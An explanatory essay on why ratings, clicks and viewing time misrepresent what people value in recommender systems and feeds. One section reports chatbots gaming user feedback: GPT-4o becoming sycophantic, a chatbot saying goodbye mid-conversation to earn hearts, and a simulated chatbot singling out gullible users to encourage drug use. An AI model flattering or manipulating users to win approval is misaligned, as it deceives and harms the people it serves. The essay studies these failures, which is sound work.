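Ranking by predicted rating would have the same problem in this model, even with honest ratings, because a niche item's average rating is lower than a popular item's. Collaborative filtering can help if it can identify the fans from their ratings of other items. But a five-star scale still doesn't show how much an item matters to someone, since a fan can only give a favorite film the same 5 that another viewer gives a film they simply enjoyed.

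### Thumbs-up and a flattering chatbot

A chatbot company can have the same problem when it trains on user feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

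During this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

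People privately rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or down, so an audience effect can't explain GPT‑4o's sycophancy. They may have liked being agreed with at the time. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. A small group of users tried the new version, and the company compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage with those of other users. These measures missed much of what the training signal missed, just as a recommender's test ratings have the same gap between reviews and private preferences as its training ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and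 released the model because users seemed to like it.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including the model's memory of users. OpenAI described no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery they caused.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of user feedback. They trained versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to the predicted chance of a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

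| Weight on "Love" | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" messages are a clear example of causal failure. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages that said goodbye were twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained chatbot therefore said goodbye more often, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert judgements, so the 16% drop isn't a direct measure of what users lost. Hearts were rare, at about one per thousand messages, so the 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

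An average like this could hide much larger effects on a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this possibility with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before the GPT-4o update. In one setting, some users gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. These users were easy to recognise because the researchers had written signs of gullibility into their descriptions. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often real users would reward it.

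*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training or selection increases flattery. In one case, which is almost the same as picking the best of a hundred films, a chatbot drafts several answers and sends the one with the highest predicted reward. This increases flattery if flattering answers are overrepresented among those with the highest predicted rewards. For example, suppose 20% of drafts flatter the user and a flattering draft outscores a randomly chosen draft 70% of the time. Sending the better of two drafts raises the share of flattering answers to 2 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 28%. More drafts can raise it further. Selection does not add flattery if the model never writes flattering drafts.

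Whether people's choices favour flattery depends on what they are judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot answers, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, people preferred the more agreeable answer 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a margin of 8.6 points. The margin rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an unsound moral claim. In a dataset built by recruiting people in five countries to capture diverse values, the margin was 1.5 points overall and −2.3 for unsound moral claims. Because the error varies by topic, it can change how answers are ranked even when its average is small.

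Preference data may not be the main source of flattery, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of flattery. After learning from example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high on flattery as they did after preference training. Preference training increased flattery in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

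These models learned from prepared comparisons between answers, not from live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the results don't contradict OpenAI's account. But they make it less likely that the ratings created the flattery from nothing. More plausibly, GPT-4o already tended to flatter somewhat, and the new signal, together with the other changes, rewarded that tendency.

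## What happens once sellers, users and the system respond to one another?

Choosing the best of a hundred films was a single decision based on existing ratings. On a working site, the predictions shown to Ana affect the ratings she gives next. Sellers look for ways to earn better scores, and some members click on things mainly to change what the site will show them. Much of the research on these responses is theory or simulation, with fewer field studies.

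### One loop, step by step

Suppose Ana thinks documentaries are worth 3 stars, but she rated the first one 4 because she was in a generous mood. The site then shows her a prediction of 4 for the second, which she also thinks is worth 3. In the anchoring experiments, a displayed prediction pulled ratings by up to about 0.35 stars for each star of difference. At that rate, she gives the second film 3.35, and the site averages her two ratings to predict 3.68 for the third. If the site had hidden its prediction, she would have rated the second film 3, and the next prediction would have been 3.5.

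| Documentaries rated | Next prediction, if the site displays it | Next prediction, if the site hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.68 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 3.53 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 3.10 |
| 100 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

The error still shrinks when the site shows its predictions, because Ana's own opinion makes up 65% of each new rating, but it shrinks more slowly. With a pull of $\alpha$ stars per star, the error after $n$ ratings is roughly proportional to $n^{-(1-\alpha)}$, compared with $1/n$ when the site hides its predictions. After ten documentaries, the error is two and a half times as large as it would be with hidden predictions.

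This arithmetic assumes that Ana keeps watching documentaries. If the site had started with a prediction of 2, it would have recommended other films, and she might never have given the ratings that would correct the mistake. An underestimate can last much longer than an overestimate because it is less likely to be tested.

### When everyone sees the average

A displayed average creates a similar loop among strangers. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, model an item that a fraction $p$ of people would like if they knew nothing of anyone else's opinion. Each person in turn gives a thumbs-up or not, and the chance that person $n$ gives one is

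$$\lambda_n p + (1-\lambda_n)\,\bar{r}_{n-1}$$

where $\bar{r}_{n-1}$ is the share of thumbs-up so far and $\lambda_n$ is the weight on the person's own opinion. The first person sees no earlier ratings, so $\lambda_1 = 1$. After that, the weight falls or stays level as ratings build up.

They prove that the average remains unbiased, meaning that lucky and unlucky starts would cancel out if the same film could be released many times. But each film comes out only once, and a lucky start takes a long time to wear off. In simulations with $p$ at 40%, they counted the ratings needed before 90% of runs were close to the right answer.

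| Eventual weight on own opinion | Ratings needed to be within 5 points | Ratings needed to be within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Under 300 | About 8,000 |
| 60% | Over 1,000 | Over 33,000 |
| 10% | Over 1 million | Over 1 million |

If the weight falls towards zero fast enough, the average never settles on the right answer, however many people rate. The anchoring experiments imply a weight of roughly 65% to 83%, a milder case than the one in the middle row. On that evidence, a popular film's average should recover from a bad start, but the average of a film with forty ratings may not.

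Knyazev and Oosterhuis also tried to correct the average after the fact. Their best method helped a lot under strong herding when it had the true weights, but most of the benefit disappeared when the weights were misjudged. They suggest estimating the weights by splitting users at random into groups that see only their own group's ratings.

That design comes from a real experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, in which listeners could download any of 48 songs. One group saw no download counts, and each of the other eight saw counts from its own members. The very best and worst songs fared similarly in every group, but the ranking of the rest varied widely. In a follow-up, false counts made some unpopular songs popular, and only the best songs eventually recovered their proper rank. Downloads measure what people try, not how much they enjoy it, so these results are evidence about choices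 more than about ratings.

### How far does an error spread?

A full recommender has more feedback loops than either of these examples, because one person's distorted rating affects predictions for other people and other items. Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022) simulated this over time in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*. Users' ratings moved towards the predictions they had seen, and the system trained on those ratings. Its predictions became less accurate, and people consumed less relevant and less varied items. When ratings moved twice as far towards the predictions, the harm more than doubled, and it was greater for less popular items.

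Briefly distorting the predictions for a few items also had long-lasting effects on what people consumed. The journal version of *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance* adds that a platform is unlikely to remove the distortion using past ratings alone. The platform needs other information, such as a record of what each person saw before rating.

These results are about simulated users. The closest field data come from house prices. Zillow, an American property site, publishes automatic estimates of home values. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* uses updates to Zillow's algorithm as natural experiments and finds that asking prices and sale prices respond to the estimates. After a home is listed or sold, Zillow quickly revises its estimates for that home and comparable ones. The study thus observes influence in both directions,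 but it had to simulate how long a disturbance lasts. In the simulation, disturbances soon died out.

People spending their savings on a house have more reason to check a number than people rating a film, so film ratings might recover more slowly. Still, the house-price result agrees with the arithmetic for Ana. When people keep some of their own judgement, the loop usually delays the correction of an error rather than making the error grow without limit.

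### Fake reviews

Sellers can create the lucky start themselves by buying fake reviews. In a 2022 study, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio found products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups, then tracked those products on Amazon. The products' average ratings and review counts rose clearly when sellers bought reviews, but the rise was short-lived.

A seller who buys reviews may also be advertising more or cutting prices, so simply comparing sales before and after would be misleading. The researchers used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate these effects and concluded that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales.

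After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, average ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, particularly for new products. One would expect this if the fake reviews had mostly led people to buy things they didn't like. If sellers of good products had bought most of the fake reviews, just to get noticed, the later reviews should have been more favorable.

### Harvesting grateful ratings

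A seller can also get misleading ratings from real buyers who rate sincerely. *Harvesting Ratings*, a 2026 paper in *Management Science*, presents a theory of how this happens. In its model, a newcomer of unknown quality competes with an established firm over two periods. Buyers rate value for money, and because rating takes some effort, they do so only if the purchase was good enough or bad enough. Later buyers see the rating and the current price, but not the price the earlier buyer paid.

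Suppose a good kettle is worth £30 to a buyer and a poor one £10. The buyer would pay between £0 and £20 to avoid the effort of leaving a rating, with every amount equally likely. A one-click rating system halves that range. The seller of a poor kettle can match the price of a good one or start with a steep discount, which the paper calls ratings harvesting.

| Seller | First price | Buyer's gain or loss | Chance of a rating | Chance with one click |
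|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good kettle | £20 | +£10 | 50%, positive | 100%, positive |
| Poor kettle, copying the price | £20 | −£10 | 50%, negative | 100%, negative |
| Poor kettle, harvesting | £5 | +£5 | 25%, positive | 50%, positive |

One-click rating makes harvesting more attractive. The same discount now gets a good rating twice as often, and copying the price of a good kettle always gets a bad rating. If sellers didn't react, a positive rating would mean as much as before, because the chances in the first and third rows both double. But in the model, more sellers of poor products switch to harvesting.

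Suppose half of all newcomers sell good kettles, and the share of poor sellers who harvest rises from 20% to 80%. The chance that a kettle with a positive rating is a good one drops from 91% to 71%. These percentages are only for illustration; the model calculates how many sellers harvest. Buyers become warier even of newcomers with good ratings, and some sellers of good products stay out of the market.

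The buyers here all rate honestly. The first buyer's rating misleads the next buyer only because the first paid £5 for the kettle and the next pays £20. The paper therefore suggests that platforms take the price paid into account when they display ratings, and discourage very deep discounts by new sellers.

It is less clear that buyers lose overall. *Ratings & Reciprocity* (Johnen and Ng, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the model with a single seller, shows that buyers can benefit overall because the discounts are real. Buyers in that model prefer ratings to be somewhat informative, but if ratings were perfectly informative, a seller with a poor product would have no reason to cut its price.

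The evidence for the theory is indirect. Other studies have found that lower prices improve ratings and that sellers with better ratings charge more. *Harvesting Ratings* cites an experiment by Luís Cabral and Lingfang Li in which paying eBay buyers $1 to leave any rating, good or bad, reduced negative ratings by 22%. This fits the idea that making rating less of a burden brings in more praise, but the buyers may just have been grateful for the dollar. None of these findings shows that one-click rating has made scores on Amazon less informative.

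### Raising every restaurant's score

Reputation inflation usually takes years, which makes its effects hard to separate from those of other changes over the same period. In *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, Aziz, Li and Telang produced it overnight by working with a food delivery company in a large Asian city. The company had lowered and spread out its displayed ratings because too many restaurants had nearly the same score. Fourteen months later, in April 2017, it reversed that change in one fairly isolated neighbourhood with 48 restaurants and kept the lower scores everywhere else.

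The average displayed rating in the neighbourhood rose from 3.45 to 4.16 stars, though the food hadn't changed. The variance of the ratings fell by 55%, and the 48 restaurants now shared 8 different scores instead of 12. The researchers compared the next four weeks with the weeks before, using the rest of the city to account for other trends.

| Outcome | Change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
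| Orders per customer | +3.5% | Weak (significant only at the 10% level) |
| New restaurants tried per week by customers who ordered | −7% | Significant at the 5% level |
| Orders per restaurant | About 10 more a week | Strong, but hard to square with the 3.5% |

People ordered slightly more and explored less. Aziz and colleagues argue that higher scores make the whole service look better, while similar scores make an unfamiliar restaurant riskier to try. The experiment changed the average and spread of scores together, so it can't confirm that each had its own effect.

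The size of the changes is also uncertain. The city's restaurants averaged 67 orders a week, so ten more would be a rise of about 15%, much larger than 3.5%. When the researchers built a closer comparison group from similar customers elsewhere, the fall in new restaurants tried grew to 25%, with a range of 6% to 40%, and the rise in orders could have been due to chance. The company didn't choose the neighbourhood at random, and a two-day service disruption accompanied the change.

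The researchers also report that sales became more concentrated. Their main evidence is their estimate that a restaurant with about 100 orders a week gained 21, while one with about 10 a week gained roughly 2. Both are increases of about 20%, so this result alone doesn't show that popular restaurants took a larger share. A standard index of market concentration also rose in the neighbourhood, which is better evidence.

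Afterwards, the company brought back the higher scores across the city and eventually the whole country, because it wanted more orders at that stage of its growth. A platform can evidently prefer ratings that it knows have become less informative. The study covers only a month, though, and customers may eventually learn that a 4.2 is ordinary.

### Rating as a message to the algorithm

Users respond to the system too. If Ana enjoys one true-crime series but doesn't want ten more, she may leave it unrated or even give it a thumbs-down. In 2024, Sarah Cen and colleagues tested for this kind of behaviour with a music player they had built. They told some participants that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and told others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants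 said they tried to steer recommendations in everyday life, and some said they ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't be shown too many of them.

The songs didn't account for the difference, so likes depend partly on what people believe a like will do. This doesn't always make them worse data. Ana's thumbs-down misstates how much she enjoyed the series, but it may be the best evidence the site has of what she wants to watch next month. It becomes a problem when the site uses it to predict ratings for other people, who might love the series and want ten more.

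Some people try to influence what others see in their feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content for this purpose. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to boost books by authors from marginalised groups.

The paper's main contribution is a theory of when this works. In it, a majority likes popular items, a minority likes niche ones, and the system can learn only the strongest patterns in the ratings. Suppose 100 people give a popular book 5 and a niche book 0, while 9 people do the reverse. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is the rating times the square root of the number of people, so it is 50 for the majority and 15 for the minority. If the system drops any pattern weaker than 20, it learns nothing about the minority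 and recommends the popular book to them as well.

Now 50 members of the majority each give the niche book an insincere 3. The weaker pattern rises to just over 20, so the system keeps it. The minority get the niche book, and everyone else still gets the popular one, because a 5 is higher than a 3.

The boost must be large enough to bring the minority's pattern above the threshold, but small enough that the system doesn't treat the helpers as members of the minority. If each helper gave the niche book a 6, it would become their own top recommendation. The plan can also fail in this example if too many people help. If all 100 joined in, liking the niche book would no longer distinguish anyone, and the weaker pattern would drop to about 13.

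Fedorova and colleagues prove that, when the conditions hold, nobody's recommendations get worse and total welfare rises. Not everyone gains, because the majority's recommendations stay the same. The guarantee covers only recommendations, not the time people spend on books they don't want. The platform also benefits, whether it aims for accurate recommendations or more activity, so a protest against an algorithm can help the company that runs it.

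The researchers then simulated a campaign using real reading histories from Goodreads, a book review site. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books. They also altered the histories of 80% of the people who mainly read the 30 most popular books, as if each person had added books by a few niche authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. But a real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers, and people could use the same technique to reduce recommendations of a book they dislike.

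### Accurate predictions and tired listeners

Following recommendations can also change what people like. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight summarises his 2026 economic model of this process. In the model, a listener needs several encounters with an unfamiliar style before enjoying it. Enjoyment then peaks, and too much exposure makes the style stale. Suppose a service could play Ana mostly rock, which she knows well, or mostly jazz, which she doesn't.

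| Her enjoyment in month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rock | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| Mostly jazz | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 23.6 |

Rock does much better than jazz in a one-month test, so the service drops jazz before the listener has had time to like it. Knight calls this myopia. Platforms usually run such tests for weeks or months, while tastes in music can take years to develop.

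The second problem in his model is that a service may treat a listener's reactions as fixed facts about the music when its own recommendations helped cause them. It might play Ana rock and correctly predict that she will like it a little less next month. Because every prediction comes true, the service appears to have her tastes right, and its data never show that she would have been happier with something else. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. In the earlier notation, $U$ depends on past recommendations, so even a perfect measure of her enjoyment today wouldn't reveal the mistake.

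Listeners in Knight's model can therefore be better off with a somewhat less accurate recommender, because it occasionally plays them jazz by mistake and gives them a break from rock. Too many mistakes make listeners worse off again. Knight also recommends that platforms play unfamiliar music on purpose, which could bring the same benefit.

All of this is theory. As Salvador (2026) notes in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, the model contains no data on subscribers to any service and doesn't estimate how many people cancel out of boredom. The result also depends on how quickly tastes develop and fade. If Ana's enjoyment of jazz never rose above 3, the service would have been right to drop it.

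A Netflix experiment with 8.5 million users gives some reason to doubt that accurate recommendations narrow what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) finds that better recommendations moved viewing from a few very popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. Overall engagement also rose. But viewing can spread across the catalogue while each person's viewing narrows, for example if one member watches only thrillers and another only baking shows. Higher engagement during an experiment also doesn't rule out boredom that takes years to set in. According to Salvador, Knight's paper proposes a more direct test, which would compare algorithmic playlists with human-curated ones and track how listeners respond to different amounts of exposure over time.

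## Do clicks and viewing time come closer than ratings?

Netflix judged that experiment by what members played, and most large platforms judge their recommendations in a similar way. They rely on engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and shares, as a sign of what people prefer. The argument for trusting it over ratings has four premises:

- **Behaviour is plentiful.** Everyone who uses a service leaves a record, including people who never rate anything.
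- **It takes no extra effort.** The record doesn't depend on who feels like giving an opinion.
- **Other people mostly can't see it.** A viewer has nobody to impress and nobody to spare.
- **It commits real time.** A two-hour film takes two hours, while five stars take one tap.

If all four hold, what people do should be a better guide to private utility than what they say. Economists call this inference revealed preference. If Ana gave documentaries 5 stars for her friends' benefit but spent her evenings watching comedies, we would infer from her viewing that she prefers comedies.

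### Why Netflix turned to viewing

When Netflix sent DVDs by post, a star rating was its main evidence that a member had watched the disc. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that with streaming, the company could see what each member played, when, on which device, and which recommendations they had seen and ignored. Other companies had already started using behaviour as evidence. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* says designers turned to clicks and purchases because people wouldn't rate everything they read or watched.

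Netflix also had a statistical reason to use viewing time. Its goal was to keep subscribers, but even good changes barely moved the cancellation rate. If half the members in a test stay, Netflix needs about two million people per version to detect a 0.1 percentage point difference in retention. Viewing time responds more readily and is strongly correlated with retention, so the company used both. Viewing time was partly a proxy for retention, which was a proxy for how much members valued the service.

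Gomez-Uribe and Hunt point out that counting hours gives far too much credit to long series, since one successful recommendation can fill several weeks of viewing. Counting distinct titles may overcorrect in favour of films. They also couldn't say whether starting to watch sooner was good for members. A member who sees a more accurate description may reject three titles and take longer, but choose better.

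Platforms still describe their systems largely in terms of behaviour. YouTube lists watch history, search history and subscriptions among its primary signals, and Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* mentions what people have recently followed, liked or engaged with. Netflix still asks for thumbs as well. According to its *How to rate TV shows and movies*, the titles with the most positive ratings get a "Most Liked" label, so thumbs now have a small public role of the kind members once wrongly thought stars had.

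### Do the premises hold?

Platforms have plenty of behavioural data, but it is unevenly spread. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. They note that a small fraction of users and items often accounts for most engagement. People can also click only on what they see, and the choice of what to show them affects how much they watch. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that engagement on Netflix would fall by 12% if the company replaced its recommender with one based on popularity. Collecting more behavioural data adds evidence about the titles that the platform already promotes.

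Clicking and watching take little effort, so they produce plenty of data, but each action is weaker evidence of what a person wants. Workshop participants generally found that deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, mattered more for retention than quick ones. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began counting viewing time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

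Viewing time is hidden from other users, but comments and reposts are public, and so are likes on many sites. A platform that adds all of these together brings back the audience effect it hoped to avoid.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these behaviours. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as caring or tradition. The values users said they held had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those that X's algorithm amplified.

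People's likes and reposts agreed with their stated values, but their replies barely did, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and stated values was slightly negative. People may reply to posts to argue with them. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post could lead X to show someone more posts like it.

However, the evidence on replies is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement events, which would be only about 65 of the 961 events the researchers could analyse. Reposts, which are fully public, matched stated values best, perhaps partly because people present themselves in the same flattering way in reposts and surveys.

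Viewing time is a real commitment, but people can watch for different reasons. Trattner (2026) observes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that a person may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they are checking whether it is true. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

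Engagement also looks better as a measure over a longer period. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which the early result was misleading:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Viewing time down 0.5% after three weeks | Recovered by three months, then rose above the comparison group |
| Facebook removed some quality rules for a random group of users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower than other users' after two years |

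People apparently kept clicking on poor material for a while and then used the service less. A platform that tested either change for only two weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

There is good evidence in favour of engagement too. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months. Their time on the service fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Ranking by predicted engagement evidently gives people something they come back for. (The ordinary feeds also included rules about quality, so engagement doesn't deserve all the credit.)

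### One more video

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what would happen if a platform cared only about its users' welfare but could observe only how long they stayed. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and watches one item after another.

After each item, the impulsive self wants more with probability $p$, a quality of the content that Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. If it does, the person carries on without really deciding to. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self gets an average value of $v$ from each item while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability $q$. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere.

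The considered self is interested for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items, and the impulsive self then adds another $p/(1-p)$. This gives

$$\text{items watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

A person who expects a negative net value doesn't visit at all. The table uses $W = 1$ and rounds the results.

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | $v$ | Items watched | Net value |
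|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.83 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.92 | 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |

A session of ten items can be worth 20 or 5 to the user, and the platform can't tell which from the session's length. As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions get longer and less valuable. Once $p$ passes about 0.91, people quit altogether, which a company that had taken longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction wouldn't expect.

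Padded content, such as a tutorial spread over ten videos when one would have been enough, keeps people watching without appealing to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises value, the engagement-maximising content must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item.

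Moreish content can also be good. Suppose $v$ rises from 3 to 4 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1, because more gripping videos are also better. Net value then rises from 10 to a peak of 11.5 when $p$ is about 0.55. Sessions keep getting longer until $p$ reaches 0.94, where net value is zero. So the platform would be right to make its content somewhat more gripping, but it couldn't tell from its own data when to stop.

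In this model, engagement is a good guide when nothing is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. A platform could check whether this is the case by asking people how worthwhile a session was. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. The platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay, but it shouldn't just minimise unwanted time, because people who never visit have no unwanted time either.

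Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection. The DVD rental study left open whether someone who puts off a serious film is making a mistake, but this assumption settles the question. Someone who thinks an aimless half-hour was well spent doesn't have the problem the researchers describe. Their model still shows that a platform can serve users badly even when its profits don't conflict with their interests.

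### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of evidence directly. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

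Participants then judged all these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions its author expressed, the emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported the tweet's leaning, any hostility towards the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations.

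| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

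If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a tweet from the engagement feed was angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. The difference in how much people wanted the tweets was much smaller, and for political tweets it favoured the chronological feed. Yet people clearly use the engagement feed more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with chronological feeds saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

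These results don't quite contradict each other. One excellent tweet might keep someone scrolling through nine dull ones, yet barely raise the average for all ten. Participants also had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many of them. But if the engagement ranking had been finding what people wanted, they would probably have preferred its tweets by a wider margin.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person had most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. However, almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

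When people wanted several tweets equally, the researchers chose those that weren't hostile to the other side instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

Nobody used the feeds built from people's answers, so the study can't show that people would have been happier with them. The pool of tweets was also very small, and engagement ranking had selected about half of it. With thousands of tweets to choose from, a platform might find civil posts from the other side that people did want to read. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

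### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, gave people recommendations and asked how they felt afterwards. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles, and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained one set of models to predict the "actual" answers and another to predict the "ideal" ones.

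In the main experiment, new participants responded to 42 of the posts, and the models used those responses to select from the ten remaining articles. Each person received either the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose "actual" and "ideal" predictions led to different articles. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to.

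| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | 1.84 | 2.19 |

The "ideal" models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" models were more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the "actual" recommendations more but felt better off after the "ideal" ones. Both kinds of recommendation did better than a random article on every measure.

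Khambatta and colleagues conclude that people would be better off if algorithms learned what they were striving for. That follows if feeling better off is the right standard, but someone who reads to relax might reasonably care more about losing half a point of enjoyment. The experiment is good evidence that judging by enjoyment and judging by feeling better off lead to different recommendations, and that clicks are closer to enjoyment than to endorsement.

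The study is weaker evidence about engagement ranking itself, because both sets of models learned from what people said they wanted, not from years of clicks. Participants also read only one article and named a price they never had to pay. People who feel improved by a finance article today may not open the tenth one next month, so the small rise in their willingness to return needs testing on a real service.

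### How much weight should each behaviour get?

Since no single behaviour is reliable, platforms add several predictions together. *Choosing the Right Weights*, the analysis by Milli and colleagues that described this practice, also works out what the weights should be. It considers three properties of a behaviour:

- **Value-faithfulness** is how much more likely a person is to do it with an item they value more.
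- **Noise** is the error in predicting it, which tends to be larger for rare behaviours.
- **Strategy-robustness** is how hard it is for the people who make the content to manipulate it.

If producers do nothing to manipulate the system and the errors are independent, the best weight for users is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the noise:

$$w_j \propto \frac{\text{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

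Suppose people are 40 percentage points more likely to like the better of two videos, but only 10 points more likely to click on it. Likes are rare, so predictions of them have a variance of 0.40, compared with 0.05 for clicks. The formula gives likes a weight of 0.4/0.4 = 1 and clicks a weight of 0.1/0.05 = 2. Clicks get twice the weight even though they are a much weaker sign of what people value.

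| Ranking method | Chance of putting the better video first |
|---|---|
| Clicks only | 62% |
| Likes only | 67% |
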